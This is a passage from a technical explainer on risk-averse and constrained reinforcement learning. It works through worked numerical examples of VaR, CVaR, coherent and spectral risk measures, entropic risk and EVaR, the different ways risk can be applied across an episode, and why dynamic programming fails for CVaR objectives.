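# Risk-averse reinforcement learning and the problem of adding constraints

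## What is risk-averse reinforcement learning, and what do constraints add?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make sequences of decisions. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and in the standard problem it learns to maximize the average total reward. Risk-averse reinforcement learning replaces the average with a measure that depends mainly on the worst outcomes, such as the mean of the worst 5%. Constrained reinforcement learning usually keeps the average but adds quantities, called costs, that must stay under set limits. Both appeal to people working on much the same applications (driving, robotics, surgery, investment), but few methods guard against the worst outcomes in rewards and costs at once.

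Prashanth and Fu (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search*, illustrate risk aversion with a commuter who has an early meeting and may choose a road that is slower on average because it is unlikely to cause a huge delay. The theory of risk-sensitive decisions dates back at least to Howard and Matheson's work in 1972. But as Prashanth and Fu point out, it was developed mostly by researchers in control, operations research and finance, while computer scientists developed reinforcement learning, and work that combines the two is more recent.

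### The decision problem

The usual model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, gives the example of a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, which is either high or low. It can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. Searching on a low battery sometimes drains it completely, and then someone has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3.

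A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or a probability for each action. If the agent follows a policy through one episode, from start to finish, the rewards add up to the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps adds about 0.86 to the return. The return is random because the same robot with the same policy may do well on one run and have a flat battery on another. The methods in this field differ in how they reduce this random return to a quantity an algorithm can maximise.

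Standard reinforcement learning takes the mean. The mean return from a state s onwards is the value of s, and the function that assigns each state its value is the value function V. The return from now on equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step on, and means add up, so the values under the best policy satisfy the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

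Here R(s,a) is the mean reward for action a in state s, and the sum runs over the next states s′. The equation reduces a choice among an enormous number of trajectories to a series of one-step choices. A programmer who knows the transition probabilities can start with any guess at V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Kevin Murphy notes in his overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so the guesses converge. When the probabilities are unknown, the agent estimates the values from experience.

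Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy is now a function with parameters θ, typically the weights of a neural network. The agent runs it for a batch of episodes, estimates which small change in θ would raise the mean return fastest, and makes that change. The estimate rests on the identity

∇E[G] = E[ G · Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. In effect, actions that came before high returns become more probable. The formula needs samples of episodes but no transition probabilities, which is why it suits problems that nobody can write down exactly. Many algorithms combine the two approaches: one network, the actor, holds the policy, while a second, the critic, learns the value function and so makes the gradient estimates less noisy.

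### From the average to the tail

An average weights each outcome by its probability and gives no extra weight to very bad ones, so the policy that is best on average can still lead to catastrophe on some trajectories. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, mention the task of finding a short path to an organ for surgery, where a path that runs close to an artery may be excellent nearly every time but occasionally disastrous.

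Two measures describe the bad end of the distribution. For a risk level α, say 0.2, the value-at-risk (VaR) is the return at the boundary of the worst α fraction of outcomes: the smallest number z such that the return is z or less with probability at least α. The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst α fraction itself, which one can write as an average of VaRs over all levels β up to α:

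CVaR_α(G) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_β(G) dβ

Take two policies. Policy A always returns 5. Policy B returns 10 with probability 0.9 and −30 with probability 0.1.

| | Mean | VaR at α = 0.2 | CVaR at α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Policy B | 6 | 10 | −10 |

An agent that maximises the mean picks B. An agent that maximises VaR at this level also picks B, because VaR is the outcome at the boundary of the worst fifth, which is 10, and the loss occupies only the worst tenth. VaR would still be 10 if the loss were 3,000 instead of 30. An agent that maximises CVaR picks A, because CVaR averages over the whole worst fifth. For B, that fifth is a tenth that loses 30 and a tenth that gains 10, so the average is (0.1 × (−30) + 0.1 × 10) / 0.2 = −10.

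A common shortcut for computing CVaR, averaging all returns at or below the VaR, is correct when returns vary continuously but can be wrong otherwise. For policy B it wrongly gives 6, because every possible return is at or below the VaR of 10, so the average includes all of them.

Lowering the risk level α makes the criterion more risk-averse. For any α of 0.1 or more, the CVaR of policy B is 10 − 4/α, which is 6 (the mean) at α = 1 and −30 at α = 0.1. The two policies tie at α = 0.8, so risk aversion that is mild by the standards of this literature is enough to reject B.

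For costs the bad end is the high end, and CVaR is the average of the highest α fraction. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, recommend VaR where failure is a definite event, such as a robot hitting an obstacle, and CVaR where the size of the loss matters too. (Their α is a confidence level, so that their 0.95 is 0.05 here.)

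Using CVaR makes computation harder because the CVaR of the return depends on whole trajectories and has no Bellman equation over the original states, as Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*.

### Limits and their price

Sutton and Barto's *Finite Markov Decision Processes* also states the hypothesis underlying the field, that any goal amounts to "the maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum" of a single reward signal. Risk-averse reinforcement learning replaces the expected value with a different objective, and constraints add signals beyond the single reward.

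The can-collecting robot shows why someone might want to add a constraint. A reward of −3 for a rescue means that one rescue cancels out the reward for three cans. The designer had to pick that number, and it determines how often the robot runs flat, but nobody can tell from the number how often that will be. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, first published in 2005, make this objection about dangerous states in general. With a large enough penalty, the best policy will mostly avoid them, but the probability of entering one remains unknown. They also doubt that a chemical plant's yield and the harm from an explosion should be added together when lives are at stake.

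In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), each step produces a reward and one or more separate costs. The discounted sum of a cost over an episode is the cost return C. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) sets out the standard form, in which the agent maximises E[G] subject to E[C] ≤ ℓ, where ℓ is the limit. The robot's designer could ask for as many cans as possible with no more than, say, one rescue a month on average.

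A Lagrange multiplier λ turns the limit into a penalty. Training maximises E[G] − λ(E[C] − ℓ), which for any fixed λ is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a penalty of λ for each unit of cost. The algorithm raises λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it, though never past zero, while the average cost is below the limit. If this process converges, it sets the robot's penalty for rescues, so the designer does not have to guess it. Whether it converges to the right policy depends on duality.

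The weakness of this constraint is that it limits only the expected cost. Suppose the limit is 1. One policy has a cost of exactly 1 in every episode. Another has a cost of 100 in one episode out of every 100 and zero in the rest. Both meet the limit and receive the same penalty from the multiplier, but their CVaRs at α = 0.05 are 1 and 20, respectively.

A related problem is that a policy can satisfy a limit on average cost and still exceed that limit in most episodes. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) gives a two-step example. At each step the agent can move, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stay, for no reward and no cost. The limit on average total cost is 1.95. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has an average cost of 1.8, which is within the limit, but with probability 0.81 it moves twice and incurs a cost of 2. The overshoot is only 0.05, and the randomness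 comes entirely from the policy's own choices.

An ordinary CMDP constrains only average cost, but it can still limit how often disasters happen if the designer can define a disaster as a yes-or-no event. Geibel and Wysotzki assign a cost of 1 when the agent enters a dangerous state and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, so the average cost equals the probability of ending up in danger. Tangri and Calliess describe the same method for cumulative cost, assigning a 1 if the whole cost return exceeds ℓ. Limiting the average of this indicator to α is then a limit on VaR, also known as a chance constraint. This method does not limit how severe the disasters are, and the agent has to learn from a signal that is almost always zero. A CVaR limit at the same α and ℓ is stricter, since any policy that meets it also meets the VaR limit, and it takes into account how far costs exceed ℓ.

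### Randomness and ignorance

All of this concerns chance in an environment whose probabilities are fixed. If the robot that searches on a low battery gets home nine times in ten, CVaR gives more weight to the time it doesn't. Not knowing whether the right figure is nine in ten or five in ten is a different problem. An agent that trains in a simulator learns the simulator's tail, which is only as accurate as the simulator's treatment of rare events. *Reinforcement Learning* covers one way to handle this uncertainty, in which the unknown parameters are treated as a hidden part of the state and the agent updates a belief about them as observations come in. Most risk-averse methods do not do this.

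*Constrained Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes* (2020) notes that coherent risk measures, a class that includes CVaR, can also account for errors in the model. CVaR does this because it equals the lowest mean return one can get by multiplying the probabilities of outcomes by factors of at most 1/α, with the total kept at 1. For policy B at α = 0.2, the largest factor is 5. If the loss were five times as likely as the model assumes, its probability would rise from 0.1 to 0.5 and the mean return would fall to −10, which is the policy's CVaR. But multiplication cannot change a probability of zero, as Godbout and Durand observe, so no choice of α guards against a failure that the simulator never produces.

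Yang and colleagues concede in the WCSAC paper that an agent with no knowledge of its environment cannot strictly keep to a limit while it explores. Unless a method specifically guarantees otherwise, its limits apply to the finished policy, not to the episodes used to train it.

### Four combinations

An average or a tail measure can go in the objective, and the same choice arises for the constraints. With CVaR as the tail measure, the main possibilities are these:

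| Objective | Constraint | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | maximise E[G] subject to E[C] ≤ ℓ |
| Risk-averse | None | maximise CVaR_α(G) |
| Average | Risk-averse | maximise E[G] subject to CVaR_α(C) ≤ ℓ |
| Risk-averse | Risk-averse | maximise CVaR_α(G) subject to CVaR_α(C) ≤ ℓ |

Averages in both places give the standard CMDP, which is where most work on constrained reinforcement learning has been done.

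Muni et al. and Godbout and Durand both study a risk-averse objective with no constraint. This objective rules out policy B, but it has only one signal, so anything the designer wants to limit has to be added to the reward as a penalty with a weight set by hand.

Chow and colleagues, WCSAC, and Tangri and Calliess all maximize average reward under a limit on the tail of the cost distribution, with Tangri and Calliess limiting VaR. In *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024) calculated how much such a limit reduces reward in a small ten-step environment where reward and cost rise together. Without any limit, the best policy earns 25 at a cost of 25. With a limit of 15 on the average cost, it earns 15. When they applied the limit to the worst half of outcomes, and then to the worst tenth, the best policy that looks only at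 the current state earned 12.07 and 9.40. A policy that could also react to how high its cost so far was, relative to what it might have been, earned 14.40 and 13.93. Most of the further loss under the tail limits therefore came from the first policy's lack of memory, not from the limits themselves. An agent of this type is risk-averse only about costs, so if policies A and B involve no costs, it still picks B.

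Risk aversion in both the objective and the constraint has been studied least. Prashanth and Fu's survey has one chapter on risk as the constraint and another on risk as the objective, but none on both. This is only suggestive, because the survey is limited to policy gradient methods and is explicitly non-exhaustive. But four years later, Tangri and Calliess still divide the literature on tail risk into papers that constrain CVaR and papers that optimise it.

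Some methods, however, allow risk measures in both the objective and the constraints. *Constrained Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes* uses coherent risk measures in both, and *Risk-Averse Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) extends the problem to agents that cannot observe the full state. Its example of a constraint is a fuel limit that should hold even in rare and costly scenarios. In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) let the user choose whether the objective and each constraint are average or risk-averse. They list Chow and colleagues as an earlier case of CVaR in both places, but this seems to be a mistake, because the problem that Chow and colleagues state minimises an average cost under a CVaR limit.

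None of these three papers solves exactly the problem in the last row of the table, which applies CVaR to the whole return and to the whole cost return. The 2020 and 2021 papers apply a risk measure at every step to the risk-adjusted value of the steps that follow. Lee and colleagues apply one to the distribution of single-step rewards.

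## Which measures of risk are used, and what are they applied to?

To make an agent risk-averse, a designer has to choose a risk measure and the random quantity to apply it to. Most papers apply CVaR to the whole return. Other measures express other attitudes to risk, and CVaR can rank two policies differently when applied to single steps instead of whole episodes.

### Two more formulas for CVaR

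The definition of CVaR as an average of VaRs is easy to interpret but awkward to optimise, because it depends on the VaR, which shifts whenever the policy changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a formula that avoids this. For returns it reads

CVaR_α(G) = maxₜ { t − (1/α) E[(t − G)₊] }

where (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The number t is a threshold. The formula starts from t and subtracts the average shortfall below t, multiplied by 1/α. Take policy B from the earlier example, which returns 10 with probability 0.9 and −30 with probability 0.1, and let α be 0.2. A threshold of 0 gives 0 − 5 × (0.1 × 30) = −15. A threshold of 10 gives 10 − 5 × (0.1 × 40) = −10, and a threshold of 20 gives −50. The best threshold is 10, which is the VaR, and the maximum of −10 is the CVaR. So the calculation produces the VaR as a by-product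 instead of needing it at the start.

For costs the signs change:

CVaR_α(C) = minₜ { t + (1/α) E[(C − t)₊] }

Once t is fixed, only an ordinary expectation remains, and an optimiser can search over decisions and t together. Rockafellar and Uryasev did this for a portfolio of large-company stocks, government bonds and small-company stocks. They replaced the expectation with an average over sampled scenarios, which turned the joint search into a linear program. The formula also helps enforce an upper limit ℓ on CVaR, because CVaR is the minimum over t and so is no higher than ℓ if any t brings the expression down to ℓ. An algorithm can therefore treat t as one more decision variable, as Lee and colleagues do for both the objective and the constraints.

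The dual form restates the property that lets CVaR account for errors in a model:

CVaR_α(G) = min E[ξG], over all ξ with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1

One can picture an adversary who chooses the factors ξ to minimize the mean return. For policy B at α = 0.2, the adversary makes the loss five times as likely, as in the earlier calculation. The dual and threshold forms always give the same CVaR for a given policy. But Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that a popular way of using the dual form to search for the best policy can fail, a problem that methods based on the threshold form do not have.

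### Coherence

In the late 1990s Philippe Artzner and colleagues asked what properties any sensible risk measure should have. They were thinking of banking regulation, but Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, argues that their answer applies far more widely. A risk measure ρ for random costs X and Y is coherent if it satisfies four axioms:

- Monotonicity: if X never exceeds Y, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).
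- Translation invariance: adding a fixed amount c to the cost adds c to the risk, so ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c.
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(hX) = hρ(X) for any positive number h.
- Subadditivity: ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

For returns, where a higher value is better, the last inequality points the other way.

Some familiar measures fail these seemingly modest requirements. For example, the mean cost plus one standard deviation violates monotonicity. A free lottery ticket that pays 100 with probability 0.01 has a cost of −100 with that probability and 0 otherwise. Its mean cost is −1 and its standard deviation is about 9.95, so its measured risk is about 8.95. Having no ticket has a risk of 0, so the measure ranks the free ticket as worse, even though it never costs more than having no ticket.

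VaR fails subadditivity. Suppose each of two machines has an independent 4% chance of a breakdown that costs 100. At α = 0.05, the VaR of each machine is 0 because the chance of a breakdown is below 5%. The chance that at least one machine breaks down is 7.84%, so the VaR of the pair is 100. The CVaR of each machine is 80 and that of the pair is 103.2, which is below the sum of 160. Rockafellar argues for subadditivity because combining two risks should not create risk that neither had. Otherwise, one could make risk disappear on paper by dividing it into smaller and smaller pieces.

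Apart from technical conditions, a risk measure is coherent exactly when it equals the worst mean that an adversary could produce by choosing from a fixed set of reweighted probabilities. Each coherent measure has its own set. For the mean, the set contains only the original probabilities. For the worst case, it contains every reweighting, and for CVaR, it contains those that multiply each probability by at most 1/α. VaR is not coherent, so it has no such set. Choosing a coherent measure means choosing which alternative models of the world to guard against.

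Positive homogeneity is the most disputed axiom, because a loss ten times as large can be more than ten times as bad if it causes a bankruptcy. Rockafellar therefore also defines coherence in an "extended sense", which drops this axiom and replaces subadditivity with convexity. Convexity means that the risk of a weighted mixture of two costs is no more than the weighted average of their risks.

### Weighting every quantile

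CVaR is coherent, but it describes risk aversion crudely. Outcomes better than the worst α fraction have no effect on it, and within that fraction every outcome has equal weight. CFA Institute's *are spectral risk measures respectable enough* (2014) points out that equal weights make the decision maker risk-neutral inside the tail. For example, policy B and a third policy, which returns 10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2, both have a mean of 6 and a CVaR of −10 at α = 0.2. An agent that maximises this CVaR is indifferent between them, although one can lose three times as much as the other.

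Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, later published as *Spectral measures of risk*, generalised CVaR to allow other weights. A spectral risk measure of the return is

ρ_φ(G) = ∫₀¹ φ(u) VaR_u(G) du

where u runs from the worst outcomes to the best and φ is the weighting function. It must be nonnegative, must never increase as u increases, and must integrate to 1. Acerbi proved that a measure of this form is coherent if and only if φ meets these conditions. For CVaR, φ is 1/α up to α and zero afterwards. For the mean it is 1 throughout. VaR would need a φ that is zero everywhere except for an infinite spike at α, and this breaks the rule against increasing. (Acerbi calls CVaR "expected shortfall" and reserves the name CVaR for the shortcut formula that goes wrong when returns are discrete. Most later authors use the two names for the same thing.)

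Any weighted average of CVaRs is a spectral measure, and conversely every spectral measure is a mixture of CVaRs at different levels. A simple one gives half the weight to CVaR at α = 0.1 and half to CVaR at α = 1, which is the mean. For policy B these are −30 and 6, so the spectral measure is

0.5 × (−30) + 0.5 × 6 = −12

The weighting function gives the same answer. CVaR at 0.1 puts a weight of 10 on the worst tenth and the mean puts a weight of 1 on everything, so φ, the average of the two, is 5.5 on the worst tenth and 0.5 on the rest. The measure is then 5.5 × 0.1 × (−30) + 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = −16.5 + 4.5 = −12. For the third policy, CVaR at 0.1 is −10 and the mean is 6, so the measure is −2. The agent is no longer indifferent and prefers the third policy to B, but it still prefers policy A, which always returns 5, to both.

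A spectral measure assumes only that the decision maker never gives worse outcomes less weight than better ones, and that an outcome's weight depends on its rank in the distribution, not its size. Acerbi sees φ as a way for an investor to express a subjective attitude to risk, and finds no purely financial argument for preferring one φ over another. But the designer has to choose a whole function, whereas CVaR requires only one number, and few designers will have a firm view about whether the worst 3% of outcomes should count twice as much as the next 3%.

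The optimisation becomes harder too, because a mixture of several CVaRs needs a threshold for each level. In *Minimizing Spectral Risk Measures Applied to Markov Decision Processes*, Bäuerle and Glauner (2020) handle the general case by searching over increasing convex functions instead of a single threshold t. They show that a finite-dimensional search can approximate this search to within a chosen error, but learning methods have had to use approaches that need less computation.

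### Utilities and exponentials

Optimized certainty equivalents (OCEs) generalise CVaR in another direction. They keep the single threshold t and change how the formula treats deviations from it. Lee and colleagues take the definition from Aharon Ben-Tal and Marc Teboulle:

OCE(G) = maxₜ { t + E[g(G − t)] }

Here g is a utility function that is concave, never decreases, and equals 0 at 0. Its slope at 0 is 1 or, if it has a kink there, 1 lies between the slopes on the two sides. For example, a person with an uncertain income G can spend an amount t now. The remainder, G − t, may be a surplus or a debt, and g(G − t) is its value to that person. Because g is concave, a debt hurts at least as much as an equal surplus pleases.

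The families of OCEs and spectral measures overlap, but neither contains the other. The OCE is the mean if g(u) = u, and it is CVaR if g has a slope of 0 for surpluses and 1/α for debts. The spectral measure computed above is also an OCE, with a slope of 0.5 for surpluses and 5.5 for debts. A mixture of CVaRs at 0.1 and 0.5 is spectral but is not an OCE, because it needs two thresholds.

An exponential utility, g(u) = (1 − e^(−βu))/β, leads to the entropic risk measure. Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives the best threshold, and the maximum turns out to equal that threshold:

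Ent_β(G) = −(1/β) log E[e^(−βG)]

The parameter β is positive, and larger values mean more risk aversion. As β approaches zero, the measure approaches the mean. Howard and Matheson studied this criterion in 1972, so its use in sequential decision problems is much older than that of CVaR. The measure fits someone whose attitude to a gamble does not depend on how much they already have. Bäuerle and Glauner cite a proof that linear and exponential utilities are the only ones whose ordinary certainty equivalent (the sure amount with the same expected utility as the gamble) is both monotone and translation invariant.

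However, the entropic measure is not positively homogeneous, so rescaling rewards can change which policy the agent prefers. At β = 0.1, policy B has a value of about −8.5 and policy A has a value of 5, so the agent picks A. If all rewards are divided by ten and β stays the same, policy B has a value of about 0.52 and policy A has 0.5, so the agent switches to B. Engineers often rescale rewards to make training more stable, and with this measure they would have to rescale β as well. CVaR doesn't have this problem, because α is a fraction of outcomes and has no units.

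Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) restores the scaling property by optimising over β. In the form that Hau and colleagues give, which rearranges to

EVaR_α(G) = max over β > 0 of { Ent_β(G) − (1/β) log(1/α) }

the second term is a penalty that prevents β from simply shrinking to zero. EVaR is coherent, so it also has an adversary. This one has no fixed cap on the factor for any single outcome but has an overall budget: the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old probabilities, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, can be at most log(1/α). For policy B at α = 0.2, that budget allows the adversary to raise the probability of the loss from 0.1 to about 0.86, where the CVaR adversary had to stop at 0.5. EVaR is therefore about −24.6, compared with a CVaR of −10.

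EVaR is never higher than CVaR at the same α, because any reweighting with factors of at most 1/α also fits within EVaR's budget. It suits a decision maker who doubts the model and would rather limit its total error than the error in each probability. Hau and colleagues note that EVaR is less popular than CVaR but is attracting growing attention. Its α is harder to explain than CVaR's, because EVaR is not the average of any particular fraction of outcomes.

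### Whole episodes, nested steps and single steps

All these measures turn one random number into one ordinary number. An episode produces a sequence of random rewards, which leaves three main places to apply a measure ρ:

| Type of risk | Formula |
|---|---|
| Static | ρ(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …) |
| Nested | ρ(r₀ + γρ(r₁ + γρ(r₂ + …))) |
| Per-stage | ρ(r_T) / (1 − γ) |

Static risk applies a risk measure once, to the whole return. Nested risk applies it at every step to the reward plus the risk-adjusted value of what follows, given what has happened so far. Per-stage risk applies it to the reward at a random step T, where step t has probability (1 − γ)γᵗ. Dividing the result by 1 − γ puts it on the scale of a whole return. In an undiscounted episode of two steps, T is equally likely to be either step, and multiplying by 2 replaces dividing by 1 − γ.

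If ρ is the mean, the three agree. If it is CVaR, they can differ even in tiny problems. Let α = 0.5 and consider an episode with two independent steps that each pay 0 or 1 with equal chance, and then two episodes whose rewards are fixed in advance:

| CVaR at α = 0.5 | Two random steps | Rewards 1, then 3 | Rewards 2, then 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Nested | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Per-stage | 0 | 2 | 4 |

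In the random episode, the return is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The worst half consists of a quarter at 0 and a quarter at 1, so the static CVaR is 0.5. Nested CVaR is calculated backwards from the second step, where the worst half of the reward is 0 whatever happened at the first. Adding this 0 to the first reward gives 0 or 1, and the worst half of that is also 0. So nested CVaR is 0, which is the return when both rewards are 0. This has a probability of only 1/4, even though α is 0.5.

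Nesting compounds caution because the adversary can double the probability of the bad outcome at every step. Over ten such steps, the mean return is 5 and the static CVaR is about 3.8, but the nested CVaR is still 0, the return of an episode in which all ten steps go badly. Such an episode has a probability of about one in a thousand. A designer who chooses α = 0.5 for a nested measure may expect mild risk aversion and get something close to worst-case planning.

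### The case for each

Static risk is the easiest to interpret. For example, static CVaR at α = 0.05 measures how a surgical robot performs in its worst 5% of operations. Rojas and Lee (2025) call interpretability static risk's main appeal in *Ergodic Risk Measures*. The standard objection is that static risk lacks time consistency. Time consistency means roughly that if two plans are the same until some later point, and one looks better from then on, that plan should not look worse now.

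Suppose the episode starts with a coin toss. Heads gives a return of 100 and ends the episode, and tails leads to a choice between policies A and B. At α = 0.5, the worst half of episodes is the half with tails, so static CVaR is the mean return after tails. This is 5 with A and 6 with B, so the agent plans to choose B. But if the agent applies CVaR at 0.5 to the rest of the episode after tails, B is worth only 2 and the agent chooses A. *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Time-Consistent Risk Measures* (Yu and Shen, 2023) cites a portfolio problem in which static risk similarly makes a risk-averse investor behave as if risk-neutral partway through.

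Whether this is a flaw depends on what the designer wants. If the goal is a good average over the worst half of episodes, B is the right choice after tails, and the agent should stick to its plan. The inconsistency appears only when the agent resets α to 0.5 halfway through. Static risk is less convenient to work with, however, because the right action can depend on what happened earlier and the ordinary Bellman equation no longer holds.

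Nested risk, by contrast, is time-consistent by construction and has its own version of the Bellman equation, but Rojas and Lee describe it as hard to interpret. As the ten-step example shows, a given α does not correspond to any fixed fraction of episodes, and the effective level of caution changes with the number of steps. This makes nested risk especially awkward for constraints. If a limit is set on the nested CVaR of fuel use, dividing the same journey into twice as many decisions can make an acceptable plan violate the limit.

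Yu and Shen use a milder alternative called expected conditional risk measures. They assess the risk of each reward given the history up to the previous step, average the results over histories, and add them up. These measures are time-consistent. With a mixture of the mean and CVaR, the problem reduces to an ordinary one in which the agent picks the next threshold t along with each action. But if bad luck puts the agent in a state with low rewards for many steps, only the first of those rewards counts as a risk. The later ones are predictable once the agent is in that state, so they are only averaged over histories.

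Unlike the other two, per-stage risk is sensitive to uneven rewards even when nothing is random. In the second table, the episode with rewards 1 and 3 has a per-stage value of 2 because half of its steps have a reward of only 1, and doubling that gives 2. The steady episode has a value of 4. An agent that maximises per-stage CVaR would give up some total reward to avoid the poor first step. Lee and colleagues present this as robustness in both value and time. As α approaches zero, their measure depends only on the lowest reward that can occur at any step, however distant, while the return discounts distant rewards heavily.

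Per-stage risk is sensible when harm happens at individual steps. A speed limit, for instance, concerns a vehicle's fastest moments, not the sum of its speeds over a journey. Per-stage risk is less suitable when harm accumulates, because it does not depend on whether bad steps fall in the same episode. Suppose the second random step in the table always copies the first. Static CVaR falls from 0.5 to 0, since half of all episodes now have a total reward of 0. If the second step always does the opposite of the first, every episode has a total reward of 1 and static CVaR is 1. Per-stage CVaR is 0 in all three cases.

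Most research on risk-averse agents uses static risk. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines the field as optimising a risk measure of the return. Hau et al. and Bäuerle and Glauner study static objectives. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts a static CVaR limit on the cost return, as WCSAC did. Nested risk is more common in work that starts from control theory and assumes known transition probabilities. This work includes the constrained papers from 2020 and 2021 that use coherent measures throughout.

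Fewer papers use per-stage risk. Lee and colleagues extend earlier work on it by Bonetti, Bisi and Restelli from unconstrained to constrained problems. Per-stage risk is also a natural choice when an agent runs forever and aims to maximise its long-run average reward per step, since there is no final return to measure. *Burning RED* (2024) applies CVaR to the long-run distribution of single-step rewards for this reason. Rojas and Lee go further and argue that neither static nor nested risk is compatible with an agent that never stops learning. Part of their argument is that static risk over an endless future would require infinite memory. This argument is weaker for discounted returns, where a running total and the current discount summarise all past rewards.

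### Objectives and limits

The definitions allow any measure of risk to be applied to objectives or constraints. Rockafellar states as a principle that "no conceptual distinction should be made" between the two, because anyone can turn an objective into a constraint by adding a variable z, minimising it, and requiring the original cost to be at most z. He accepts averages where ups and downs can safely cancel out over a long period, but calls them "generally ridiculous" as constraints. Nobody would be satisfied with a building that is safe on average. By the same principle, someone who limits the tail of the costs should explain why the average is good enough for the reward.

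Rockafellar's tutorial also includes the problem studied least in reinforcement learning, which has CVaR in the objective and in every constraint. This problem is not especially difficult for a single decision. Each CVaR gets its own threshold, and if the costs are linear in the decision and there are finitely many scenarios, the whole problem becomes a linear program. But this formulation covers one choice followed by one random outcome, whereas a reinforcement learning agent makes many choices and sees part of the outcome before each one. Rockafellar leaves dynamic programming outside the tutorial's scope.

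## Why does dynamic programming fail for risk-averse objectives?

Dynamic programming, the method behind the Bellman equation, solves a problem backwards. It finds the best action in every state at the last step, then at the step before, and so on, without revisiting later choices. This works for the mean return because the mean from any state is the average of the means from the states that can follow it. An action that raises the mean from a later state therefore raises the mean of the whole episode, however the agent reached that state.

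The CVaR of the whole return is not the average of the CVaRs from the next states, and an action that improves the CVaR from some state onwards can lower the CVaR of the whole episode. So a plan that looks best at the start can stop looking best partway through, and the best action can depend on rewards the agent has already collected.

### Plans that change partway

A small problem from Hau and colleagues shows most of what can go wrong. An episode starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. In state 1, the agent chooses between a safe action, which gives a reward of 0, and a risky action, which gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. In state 2, it has no choice and receives 10. The episode then ends.

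Let α be 0.7. An agent in state 1 that considers the worst 70% of outcomes from there prefers the risky action. The risky action has a CVaR of (0.4 × (−50) + 0.3 × 100) / 0.7, or about 14.3, while the safe action has a CVaR of 0.

Before the episode starts, the ranking is reversed. A policy that takes the risky action returns −50 with probability 0.2, 10 with probability 0.5 and 100 with probability 0.3. The returns of −50 and 10 make up the worst 70% of outcomes, so the returns of 100 don't affect the CVaR, which is about −7.1. The safe policy has a CVaR of about 2.9. The best plan is therefore to take the safe action in state 1, but an agent that reapplies α = 0.7 when it reaches that state takes the risky action instead.

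This is time inconsistency. In the coin-toss example of the previous section, the opposite happened, and the agent planned boldly but later became cautious. Optimising the CVaR in each state separately can therefore make the agent either too cautious or too bold, so choosing a slightly higher or lower α can't correct the error.

### Why past rewards matter

Now suppose that the agent first receives 0 or 20 with equal probability. Either way it then reaches the same state, where it chooses between the policies A and B used earlier: A pays 5 for certain, and B pays 10 with probability 0.9 and −30 with probability 0.1. At α = 0.5, the four possible plans compare as follows:

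| After a reward of 0 | After a reward of 20 | CVaR of the return |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 5 |
| B | B | 4 |
| A | B | 3.5 |
| B | A | 6 |

The best plan takes B after a reward of 0 and A after a reward of 20. After a reward of 0, the episode falls in the worst half whatever happens next, so only the mean matters, and B has the higher mean. After a reward of 20, the episode can fall in the worst half only through B's loss, so the agent should avoid B. A policy that depends only on the current state must choose the same way in both cases, so its CVaR is at most 5. Randomizing between A and B doesn't help, because a mixture of two return distributions never has a higher CVaR than the better of the two.

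Carpin, Chow and Pavone (2016) point out in *Risk Aversion in Finite Markov Decision Processes Using Total Cost Criteria* that the search generally has to include policies that depend on the whole history. The number of histories grows exponentially with episode length, so an algorithm needs a short summary of the past.

In the example, the summary is the agent's reward so far, since nothing else about the past matters. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) supports this with the opposite case, in which no reward accumulates before the end. It studies problems where the agent only decides when to stop and receives a single payment at that moment, and it proves that some optimal rule for CVaR depends only on the current state and the time.

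### Keeping a running total

The threshold formula for CVaR shows how to use that summary. Searching for the best policy and searching for the best threshold t are both maximisations, so they can be done in either order:

max over π of CVaR_α(G) = maxₜ { t − (1/α) · min over π of E[(t − G)₊] }
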